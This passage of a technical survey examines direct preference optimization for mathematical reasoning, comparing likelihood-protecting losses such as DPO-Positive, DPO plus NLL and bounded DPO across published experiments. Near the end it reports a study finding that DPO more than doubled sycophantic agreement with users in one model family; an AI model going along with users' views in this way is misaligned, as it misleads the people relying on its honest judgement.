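In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses with Pythia models' win rate on summarization, as judged by GPT-4. As the likelihood fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. They concluded that some fall in likelihood was necessary for improvement.

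*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) also found no simple relationship in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on chat data. Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen responses nor a larger gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses reliably produced better answers. The paper suggests monitoring the ten most likely tokens at each position instead. Performance tended to decline when the probabilities of these tokens became more uneven or when their total probability fell.

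Both results make it hard to treat a fall in likelihood as harmful in itself, at least outside mathematics.

### A mathematics experiment with the opposite result

The clearest evidence against the likelihood explanation in mathematics is in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, by Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024). They trained models to solve GSM8K and MATH problems by writing Python code, reading its output, and continuing for up to six turns. Their version of DPO uses the standard loss but leaves the Python interpreter's output tokens out of it.

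For their main test, Xiong and colleagues started with Google's Gemma-1.1-it-7B, which had been through three passes of SFT on 510,000 solutions. They ran three rounds of DPO, each with new problems. For each problem, they sampled 20 solutions from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model, then paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one. This gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. They updated the reference model after every round.

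They then repeated the training with an extra loss term that raises the log-probability of the chosen solution. They also tried the term on a much weaker starting model, which had received only 100 steps of SFT. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Full SFT (starting model) | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Further SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 79.2 | 47.3 |
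| Three rounds of DPO | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps of SFT (weak starting model) | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| One round of DPO | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| One round of DPO with the likelihood term | 61.0 | 30.1 |

With the fully trained starting model, the term made the chosen solutions more likely, as intended. Two hundred steps into the third round, their average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it. The rejected solutions averaged −222 with the term and −350 without it. Yet accuracy was lower with the term on both benchmarks, and the best model came from the second round rather than the third.

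Xiong and colleagues think the likelihood term made the model concentrate on too few kinds of solution. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they took all 30 samples from the current model, which also reduces variety, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.1% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH. Lost variety matters more in repeated training, because each round's model generates most of the next round's data, so the term might do less harm in a single round of DPO on a fixed dataset.

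The comparison has other weaknesses. Each run sampled its own pairs, so the −126 and −166 come from different solutions, which may also differ in length. They are also levels rather than changes since the start of training, so they don't show how far the likelihood of the chosen solutions fell. If we treat the scores as independent, the accuracy differences are 1.5 standard errors on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, which is suggestive, but one more run of each could change the conclusion.

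For the weak starting model, the same term instead raised accuracy by 3.2 and 2.2 points. Pang and colleagues also found that such a term helped when they started from a chat model that had received no SFT on the problems. But a term that raises the probability of correct solutions is itself a form of SFT, which a poorly trained model probably needs anyway. So neither these gains nor the stronger model's lost accuracy shows whether falling likelihood was harmful or helpful.

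### Does DPO remove correct solutions?

If DPO made correct solutions less likely as a group, a model should be less likely to produce one even with many attempts. But Xiong and colleagues found that their DPO models solved more problems than the SFT models when given a few attempts per problem, and about as many when given more than 16.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) shows a similar pattern in models trained on formal reasoning problems whose solutions a program can check. DPO improved average accuracy over SFT for models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and made them more consistent across repeated attempts. It hardly changed which problems they could solve at all. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the SFT model solved another 8.

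These models all improved, so their results can't explain why other models get worse. The results do show that a model can train on wrong solutions and still be able to produce correct ones.

### Learning without rewarding correct solutions

Reinforcement learning offers a stronger test because researchers can entirely remove either the updates that make solutions more likely or those that make them less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH problems, sampling eight new solutions per problem at each step. One version of the training only penalised wrong solutions, and another only rewarded correct ones.

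Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only with penalties for incorrect solutions raised its pass@k at almost every $k$ up to 256, and its accuracy with one attempt was close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. Training it only with rewards for correct solutions also raised its accuracy with one attempt, but with more than eight attempts it solved fewer problems than before training. The rewards had made the sampled correct solutions more likely and other correct solutions less likely.

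Deng and colleagues' GRPO experiments also show that a larger increase in the likelihood of correct solutions does not always bring higher accuracy. When they removed the penalty on wrong solutions, a single update often raised the log-probability of correct solutions several times as much as ordinary GRPO did, but full training without the penalty gave lower accuracy.

Penalties alone don't always work. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that they only matched another reinforcement learning method on pass@32 for a Qwen mathematics model, and concluded that the stronger result holds only for certain models. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), rewarding correct solutions consistently worked better on logic tasks the model was weak at. This is probably because the probability removed from a penalised solution goes to alternatives that were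 already likely. For these Qwen models, the alternatives in mathematics often include a correct solution, but a model that is bad at a logic task may replace one wrong solution with another.

Reinforcement learning on new samples stops penalising a wrong solution once the model stops producing it, while DPO on a fixed dataset keeps lowering its likelihood. So although these experiments show that a model can improve without any direct reward for correct solutions, they don't show that DPO's penalties are safe.

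### Could too much training cause both?

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that the likelihood of chosen responses predicts performance under DPO. It compares 16 DPO configurations for models that use software tools for customer-service tasks. An increase in the likelihood of chosen responses relative to the reference model was a better guide for selecting a checkpoint than the margin or the share of pairs the model ranked correctly. This fits the result above that a rise in likelihood is more informative than a fall.

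But the configurations also differed in $\beta$, learning rate and number of training steps. A run that changes the model too much could lower the likelihood of the chosen responses and separately make the model worse at the task. The two effects would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

More updates alone can greatly reduce the likelihood of chosen responses. In the GPT-2 experiment from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, that likelihood kept falling between the 100th and 1,000th passes through the data. In summarisation runs by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, models with a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model produced their best summaries after about a quarter of one pass, then got worse as they drifted further.

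The learning rate had a similar effect in mathematics. Xiong and colleagues' model lost its reasoning ability after a few training steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but improved with DPO at 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷. Xiong and colleagues connect the collapse to the falling probability of chosen solutions, but a high learning rate changes much else in the model.

The penalty on wrong solutions might also lower both the likelihood of correct solutions and accuracy. Oh and colleagues argue that this penalty can damage the model's overall performance. If so, weakening it might raise both likelihood and accuracy, but that would not show that one caused the other.

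### What would settle the question?

The first step would be to measure the log-probability of a fixed set of correct solutions at regular checkpoints, along with accuracy and pass@k on the same problems. The set should include solutions to problems that were not used in training. The results would mean different things depending on the cause:

| Measurement | If the decline causes the harm | If too much training causes both |
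|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Correct solutions to new problems decline before or as accuracy falls | Either can fall first |
| Problems the model no longer solves | Mostly those whose correct solutions lost probability to wrong ones | Spread widely, with losses on unrelated tasks too |
| An earlier checkpoint | Accuracy recovers only as correct solutions regain probability | Accuracy recovers even if they remain less likely than at the start |
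| Runs that moved equally far from the reference model | Higher chosen likelihood goes with higher accuracy | Chosen likelihood makes little difference |

Even a perfect match with the middle column would not rule out every other cause, so a developer would also have to change the likelihood of the chosen solutions deliberately. Adding a likelihood term for them does this, but it also adds SFT. A useful control would apply the same amount of extra SFT to correct solutions from other problems, with no likelihood term for the chosen solutions in the preference pairs. Both runs should use the same learning rate and number of updates, and the wrong solutions should lose about the same amount of probability in each. If accuracy held up only in the run with the likelihood term for the chosen solutions, that would be good evidence that their falling likelihood lowers accuracy. If it held up in both,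 the extra SFT would be the more likely explanation.

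## Do losses that protect the correct solution restore accuracy?

The most direct remedy for likelihood displacement is positive regularization, which adds a term to the DPO loss to keep or raise the probability of the chosen response. This term is itself a form of SFT, so a fair test must compare the new loss with both standard DPO and SFT on the same solutions.

### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive (2024) penalizes the model only while the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. Let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give a loss equivalent to

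$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)\big]\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yuan and colleagues place the penalty outside the square brackets, so $\beta$ does not multiply it. With $\beta=0.1$, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 in their version does the same as a $\lambda$ of 5 in the formula above. All values of $\lambda$ for DPO-Positive here refer to the formula above. The usual abbreviation, DPOP, can also mislead. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a different method, which penalizes the response that the reference model writes under greedy decoding.

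If the chosen response has gained probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in standard DPO. If it has lost probability, the bracket becomes $(1+\lambda)\Delta_w-\Delta_l$, and one training step changes the parameters in proportion to

$$(1+\lambda)\,g_w-g_l$$

The upward push on the chosen response now has weight $1+\lambda$, while the downward push on the rejected one still has weight 1. In the earlier worked example, the squared gradient norms were 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product was 5. The chosen log-probability changes by $4(1+\lambda)-5$ and the rejected one by $5(1+\lambda)-9$. The chosen log-probability stops falling at $\lambda=0.25$, and the rejected one rises when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8.

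Cho and colleagues used $\lambda=5$, following the original work. In the example, this makes the chosen response gain 19 and the rejected one gain 21, so the margin shrinks while the penalty is active. The loss still falls because the chosen response's gain has six times the weight of the rejected one's.

The penalty is active only briefly, though. Training starts exactly at the reference level, so the first step is an ordinary DPO step and the chosen response loses 1. The penalty then switches on, raises the chosen response back above its starting level, and switches off again. If the steps are small and the gradients don't change, the penalty is active on about one step in twenty. DPO-Positive therefore keeps the chosen response near its original probability, but the rejected one falls more slowly, losing an average of 2.75 per step instead of 4.

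Cho and colleagues saw this behaviour in a toy network with four prompts and four possible responses to each, where DPO-Positive kept the chosen responses from losing probability but hardly made them more likely. In language models, however, the chosen responses became more likely in Cho and colleagues' chat experiment and Yuan and colleagues' summarization runs. The fixed-gradient example is only a rough guide because real gradients change during training and pairs affect each other.

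The penalty depends on the probability of the whole response, so it can stay off even when individual tokens become less likely. In the pen example with 22 later shared tokens, every token after "56" has lost probability, but the correct solution as a whole is still slightly more likely than at the start, so the penalty stays off.

### DPO plus a likelihood term

The other common approach adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. Researchers call this DPO plus NLL, for negative log-likelihood. Pang and colleagues used

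$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

with $\alpha=1$. The weight on the upward push is now $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)+\alpha/|y_w|$, and the weight on the downward push is still $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. The added term has no switch. It acts from the first step, whether or not the chosen response has lost probability, and it keeps its full weight as the margin grows.

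For a 200-token solution with $\beta=0.1$, the term starts small and later dominates. The last column shows the same worked example with the weights applied.

| Margin | Weight of each DPO push | Added NLL weight | Upward weight ÷ downward weight | Effect on the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 1.1 | Both fall |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 1.4 | Chosen rises, rejected falls |
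| 30 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.1 | Both rise |

If the gradients stayed fixed, the margin would stop growing at about 41. Standard DPO on correctness pairs has no such stopping point, so the NLL term may also help by limiting how far training lowers the probability of wrong solutions.

Cho and colleagues criticize the NLL term for dominating training. They calculate that with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it outweighs DPO's push on the chosen response by at least ten to one. But their formula doesn't divide the term by the response's length. With that division, the NLL term in this example starts at a tenth of DPO's push instead of 20 times its size. Two developers who both report $\alpha=1$ could therefore be training with very different losses.

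No fixed ratio of the two weights suits every pair, so Yuan and colleagues suggest setting it to $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the ratio of the gradient norms. To first order, this never lowers the probability of the chosen response or raises that of the rejected one. The suggested ratio corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$ in the worked example, but a developer would have to measure both gradients to find it.

### Effects on shared text

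Under standard DPO, the upward push on a shared prefix from the correct solution cancels the downward push from the incorrect one. A protective term strengthens the upward push, so the two no longer cancel. DPO-Positive raises the prefix's probability with a weight of $\lambda$ while its penalty is active, and the NLL term raises it throughout training.

After the first difference between the solutions, the result depends on the strength of the term. The table extends the pen example to DPO-Positive with its penalty active. A later shared token keeps its earlier probabilities of 0.9 in the correct solution and 0.7 in the wrong one, and a push in one context is assumed to carry over fully to the other. The table also assumes that each prefix token has a probability of 0.9 and that, where the model chooses between "56" and "54", one other number has the remaining 0.1.

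| Change in log-probability | Standard DPO | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shared prefix token | 0 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| "56" in the correct solution | +0.9 | +1.7 | +3.0 |
| "54" in the wrong solution | −1.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Each later shared token, correct solution | −0.04 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Each later shared token, wrong solution | −0.12 | 0 | +0.18 |

The contrast between "56" and "54" gets stronger, as a developer would want. But at $\lambda=5$, the later text gains more probability in the wrong solution than in the correct one. With 100 later tokens, the wrong solution as a whole would become more likely. This may do little harm, since the later steps are correct arithmetic and the model is now less likely to write the "54" that leads to them.

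At the start of training, a length-normalized NLL term barely affects the later tokens in the correct solution. For a 200-token solution, it multiplies the upward push by only 1.1, so each later token loses 0.038 instead of 0.040.

### Results with Llama 2 in 2024

Pang and colleagues published the best-known evidence for the NLL term in April 2024. They used the term in Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, which samples solutions from the current model, trains on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, and repeats with the new model. In the first round, they trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, released in 2023, on the same pairs with and without the NLL term. The table gives percent accuracy with greedy decoding, including on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions.

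| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Standard DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO plus NLL | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO plus NLL, third round | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

On GSM8K, the combined DPO and SFT loss scored 11.3 points higher than DPO alone and 7.9 points higher than SFT alone. The gain over SFT is more than four standard errors. Correct solutions alone can't account for it, so the wrong ones must have provided a useful training signal that standard DPO failed to exploit.

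On MATH, most of the benefit came from SFT. The combined loss beat DPO by 5.3 points but beat SFT by only 0.9, a difference within the noise. On ARC, DPO already beat SFT by 3.0 points, and the NLL term added another 2.0.

Running SFT before DPO did not make up for leaving out the NLL term. If DPO started from the SFT checkpoint whose scores appear in the table, it lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH. The GSM8K score still remained above that of the original chat model. Training with the combined DPO and NLL loss reached 73.1% on GSM8K whether or not SFT came first.

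Pang and colleagues suggest that the NLL term helped because it stopped the chosen solutions from losing probability. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO, especially after SFT, and more likely with the NLL term. On MATH and ARC, however, their log-probabilities rose slightly under DPO. The NLL term therefore improved MATH accuracy even though there was little or no loss of probability to prevent. The extra SFT is a more natural explanation for that improvement, especially since SFT alone did almost as well.

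Further rounds raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from updating the model and sampling new solutions. Standard DPO did not get the same repeated training, so only the first-round scores compare the losses fairly.

The current model had a reasonable chance of producing each of the model-written solutions. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the NLL term is necessary when the solutions come from other models. They also started from a model that solved an eighth of MATH problems. A 2026 study started from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that solved 82.8% of MATH-500 problems. A model like that probably has less to learn from SFT on correct solutions.

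Later experiments with better-trained models had mixed results. Adding an SFT term helped in Pan and colleagues' work on shorter reasoning but lowered accuracy in Xiong and colleagues' three-round experiment.

In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a more visible failure in models that process images and text. DPO on large preference datasets could make these models repeat themselves and fail to explain their answers sensibly. The researchers combined DPO with an NLL term and a third loss that judges each response separately. Training with this mixture on a new dataset of about 3 million pairs raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, from 58.3% to 67.0%. This increase reflects the new data and all three losses, so it shows little about the effect of the NLL term alone.

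### Bounded DPO and a test of DPO-Positive

Cho and colleagues tested DPO-Positive on mathematics as a baseline for their own method, bounded DPO (BDPO). BDPO limits how much the model can lower the loss by making the rejected response less likely. In the rejected part of the loss, it replaces the trained model's probability with a weighted average of the trained and reference models' probabilities. Let $u$ be the rejected response's current probability divided by its original one, and let $\mu$ be the trained model's share of the average. The loss is then

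$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w-\log(\mu u+1-\mu)\big]\Big)$$

With $\mu=0.5$, the value Cho and colleagues recommend, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most 0.69 to the bracket. Any further improvement has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. They also prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability if every step lowers the loss.

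BDPO's downward push on the rejected response starts at half the strength of its upward push on the correct one and fades quickly. Once the rejected response is 20 times less likely than at the start, the downward push is about 5% as strong as the upward one. For a 200-token solution, this takes an average drop of only 0.015 in each token's log-probability. After that, BDPO trains almost entirely on correct solutions.

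For the mathematics test, Cho and colleagues applied SFT to Qwen2.5-0.5B and then trained it for one pass through UltraInteract, the dataset of reasoning pairs used to train Eurus. They chose the better of two learning rates for each loss and ran each configuration once. The GSM8K prompts included four worked examples.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Problems solved out of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 27.45 | 362 |
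| DPO plus NLL | 26.91 | 355 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 | 383 |
| BDPO | 29.95 | 395 |

DPO-Positive solved 21 more problems than DPO, a difference of 0.9 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. BDPO's lead over DPO is 1.4 standard errors. BDPO also beat DPO at every value of $\mu$ tested, which makes a real advantage more plausible, though the best value was identified on the same benchmark. We don't have a GSM8K score for the model before preference training, so we don't know whether DPO had lowered its accuracy or whether the other losses restored it.

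The experiment gives weak support for DPO-Positive and none for the NLL term. Pang and colleagues' large gain might depend on using pairs sampled from the model being trained, whereas the UltraInteract solutions came from other models. It might also depend on model size, since the model in this experiment has 0.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama-2-70B.

Cho and colleagues also trained the same small model with different losses for 100 passes through 1% of the UltraFeedback chat data, then asked each resulting model to solve $X^2+3=12$. The DPO-plus-NLL model produced a string of unrelated fractions. The DPO-Positive model calculated 12 − 3 as 8 and answered 0.8. The BDPO model correctly answered 3 or −3, although its working included the error $X^2+3=9$. One prompt after such extreme training isn't enough to rank the methods, but it shows that raising the chosen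 responses' probability doesn't by itself prevent a model from breaking down.

### A 2026 comparison on nearly identical pairs

*Surgical Post-Training* tests several losses on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off. To build the pairs, the researchers collected the model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct them with as few changes as possible. They discarded corrections that changed too much of the text, leaving about 4,000 pairs. Pairs this similar should be the most prone to displacement.

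Besides SFT and DPO, they trained the model with a binary loss that treats each response as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_l)$$

This loss protects the chosen response without a term that switches on and off. The upward push on the chosen response has a weight of $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta_w)$, which grows as that response loses probability. The downward push on the rejected response has a weight of $\beta\sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$, which shrinks as that response loses probability. If the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected one's by 20, with $\beta=0.1$, the upward push is about six times as strong as the downward push. DPO-Positive with $\lambda=5$ would give about the same ratio, while standard DPO would keep it at 1.

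A control called Reward-SFT uses only the first half of the binary loss, so it is not trained on the wrong solutions. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics tests and scores on two tasks absent from the training data. One task is analysing positions in the game Connect Four, and the other is IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | Mathematics | Connect Four | IFEval |
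|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| Standard DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Binary loss | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| Binary loss with a shift | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO left the mathematics average unchanged, while the binary losses raised it by about 5 points. DPO's accuracy did change on individual tests, rising by 2.4 points on MATH-500 and falling by 4.0 on AMC, which has far fewer problems but counts equally in the average. SFT alone produced most of the binary losses' gain, as it had for Llama 2 on MATH.

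The researchers attribute the binary losses' success to treating the two responses separately, but the shifted version complicates this explanation. It subtracts a running average of the chosen and rejected rewards from every reward, where a response's reward is $\beta$ times its change in log-probability. If all pairs had the same two rewards, the upward and downward pushes would be equally strong, as in DPO, and the loss would have the same gradient as twice a DPO loss with half the $\beta$. Real pairs differ, so the two losses aren't identical, but the best-scoring method may be closer to DPO than it looks. Its advantage could come partly from pushes that weaken more slowly as the margin grows.

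The Connect Four scores are hard to interpret. DPO nearly tripled the starting score after training only on mathematics, and Reward-SFT, which does not train on wrong solutions, raised it even more. The models may be reasoning better, but a change in how they format their answers could also produce a jump this large.

### The costs of protection

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a term that raises the probability of the whole solution teaches the bad reasoning too. The risk is greatest for multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses among four options will be right on about 7 or 8 of 30 samples, and each lucky guess can become a chosen response. The NLL term keeps raising the probability of such responses after DPO's own effect has faded, while DPO-Positive's added term stops raising it once a flawed solution is back at its original probability. Pang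 and colleagues acknowledge the noise from lucky guesses on ARC, though accuracy still improved there.

Raising the probability of particular solutions can also make the model's answers less varied. For a single pair, BDPO's loss is lowest when the model writes the chosen response every time, which is a poor goal when a problem has many correct solutions. Pang and colleagues' voting results offer a rough check, because voting over 32 samples helps only if the samples differ. On GSM8K, voting eliminated 34% of the original model's errors and 39% of the errors after four rounds of training, which shows no sign of lost variety. On ARC, the share fell from 23% to 9% after three rounds. That drop may reflect lost variety, but voting gains also depend on which problems remain unsolved, so pass@k would be a better test.

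Protecting the correct solution can also weaken the suppression of wrong ones. *Surgical Post-Training* found that training on the corrected solutions alone, with either SFT or Reward-SFT, made the original wrong solutions more likely. It attributes Reward-SFT's lower mathematics score to this, though SFT also made the wrong solutions more likely and still gained 3.7 points. BDPO could have the same problem, since it becomes almost identical to Reward-SFT once the rejected response becomes slightly less likely. The NLL term avoided the problem in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K run, where the rejected solutions became less likely while the chosen ones became more likely.

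A protective term whose push never weakens may also damage other abilities. SFT on the corrected solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score by 3.0 points, while Reward-SFT raised it slightly with the same solutions. *Surgical Post-Training* attributes the difference to the reference model, which weakens Reward-SFT's push as a response becomes more likely than it was at the start of training. But the SFT run used a learning rate five times that of the binary losses, which might account for some of the forgetting. An NLL term has the same constant push as SFT, so a developer who adds one should also test the model on tasks outside mathematics.

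Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that standard DPO has a related weakness. If the reference model is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others, then under their assumptions a model that minimizes the DPO loss can't improve where the reference is poor without getting worse where it is optimal, because the loss regularizes both in the same way. The theorem covers a broad family of losses, but not DPO-Positive or DPO plus NLL, which treat the chosen response differently from the rejected one. Those losses might avoid the trade-off, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. It also defines an optimal model as one whose probabilities reflect how people's preferences are divided, which doesn't suit problems with one right answer well.

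## When does direct preference optimization improve reasoning?

Standard DPO has raised accuracy in several experiments without an added term to protect the chosen response. MetaMath-Mistral-7B improved in one study and got worse in another, but the studies differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Experiments that change only one condition are more useful, but few exist, and for some conditions there seem to be none.

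### The starting model

A developer can build correctness pairs from a model's own solutions only if the model sometimes solves the problems. *DiffCoT* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B and Ministral-3-8B failed every AIME competition problem from 1983 to 2025, and that repeated sampling produced too few correct solutions for preference training to be feasible.

More sampling helps models that succeed occasionally. Xiong and colleagues covered 60% of their training problems in the first round with 6 samples per problem, 83% with 12, and 92.5% with 30. After three rounds of DPO, MATH accuracy was 49.2% with 6 samples and 51.2% with either 12 or 30.

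They also varied the amount of SFT before DPO. The table shows percent accuracy before and after three rounds of DPO on Gemma-1.1-it-7B.

| Passes of SFT | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.1 → 80.6 | 41.1 → 46.7 |
| 2 | 75.3 → 82.4 | 44.0 → 49.8 |
| 3 | 77.5 → 83.9 | 46.1 → 51.2 |

More SFT before DPO gave a better final model. Xiong and colleagues see a trade-off between the two, with DPO adding less after more SFT, but these scores barely show it, since the largest gains from DPO came after two passes of SFT. They contrast their result with earlier work on chat, where a model given more than one pass of SFT got worse with longer DPO training.

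This SFT used another model's solutions rather than the chosen responses in the pairs. When Pang and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen responses and then applied DPO, the DPO step lowered mathematics accuracy, so prior SFT doesn't guarantee a gain.

### How much does DPO add to supervised fine-tuning?

*Sequent-Prover* reports some of the highest scores after DPO, but most of the improvement came from SFT. Its models translate a problem into a formal program and run it with Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. The researchers collected transcripts from a larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, and used SFT to train their models on those that reached the right answer with sound use of the solver. They then used standard DPO to train the models to prefer these transcripts over failed or poorly supported ones. The table shows the percentage of correct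 attempts across 7,254 problems and the percentage of problems solved on all four attempts.

| Model | Measure | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Each attempt | 85.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| | All four | 64.1 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Each attempt | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| | All four | 85.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Each attempt | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| | All four | 97.7 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

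SFT accounted for 10.4 points of the 4B model's 11.4-point gain in per-attempt accuracy, and 2.4 points of the 9B model's 2.9-point gain. DPO accounted for the improvement only in the 27B model, which had little room to improve.

DPO's share might also come from the extra training rather than from the rejected transcripts. To test this, the researchers replaced DPO with additional SFT that used the same amount of computation. On 1,000 problems from five harder test sets, the 4B model got 58.5% of attempts right after the original SFT, 59.1% after the additional SFT and 60.3% after DPO. It solved 40.9%, 44.0% and 43.9% of the problems, respectively, on all four attempts. DPO was slightly ahead of the additional SFT on the first measure and level with it on the second, but 1,000 problems are too few to tell whether such a small gap is real.

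Every model in these comparisons could call Z3, including the untrained ones, so the scores don't measure how much the solver contributes. The models did learn to use it better, again mostly through SFT. The share of the 4B model's solver calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.1% after SFT and was 19.0% after DPO. DPO had a clearer effect on the quality of the evidence, raising the 4B model's rate of correct answers with valid solver support by 5.0 points over SFT.

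Xiong and colleagues found a larger benefit from using wrong solutions. They compared three rounds of DPO with further SFT on each model's own correct solutions. Across four starting models, DPO scored 2.1 to 4.7 points higher on GSM8K and 1.7 to 3.9 points higher on MATH.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT hurt performance, while DPO on the same chosen responses improved it. The report, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers a family of open models, some of which write long reasoning before they answer. The developers took chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a far weaker model, without checking individual answers. The table gives percent accuracy for a development version of the 7B reasoning model. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

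| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 71.0 | 58.8 | 56.5 | 83.9 |
| More SFT on the chosen responses | 61.0 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 75.7 | 66.3 | 60.9 | 82.8 |

The developers suspect that the chosen responses were worse than the data the model had already learned from, so imitating them made the model worse. Imitation lowered all four scores while DPO raised three of them, so the rejected responses must have supplied much of the useful signal. A gentler SFT run might have lowered the scores less, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

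DPO also improved pass@k on AIME for up to 32 attempts, whereas Xiong and colleagues' models improved only when given a few attempts. DPO still helped when it was followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In single runs of the 7B model, the average over ten benchmarks was 70.1% after SFT, 71.9% after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1% after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

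The gains were larger for the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning. After DPO, the 7B version's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 79.6% on MATH and from 6.7% to 23.5% on AIME 2024. The 32B version's rose from 74.4% to 86.6% on MATH and from 30.6% to 51.1% on ZebraLogic. These results have no SFT control, and the gains may simply come from learning Qwen3-32B's better solutions.

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for these models had 125,000 pairs that relied on the difference between the two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The same study found a drawback in the 7B family, whose rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user's view) more than doubled after DPO.

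*Olmo 3* follows the preference training of *Tülu 3* in at least some respects, and *Tülu 3* used a length-normalized loss. The gains in *Olmo 3* are therefore good evidence that a DPO stage improves reasoning, but they may not be good evidence that the standard loss does.

*Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025) also proposes DPO for models that have stopped improving under SFT. It reuses the long SFT solutions as chosen responses, pairs them with short rejected ones, and reports better reasoning. These pairs favor longer reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones would help.

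### Who should write the responses?

The squeezing effect is a reason to prefer on-policy pairs. Yan and colleagues' Baichuan2 experiments come closest to a controlled test of whether they help, but the results varied between models and benchmarks. The pairs written by Baichuan2-33B were also fully on-policy only for the 33B model. Xiong and colleagues got slightly worse results when they sampled only from the current model than when they added solutions from the previous round's model.

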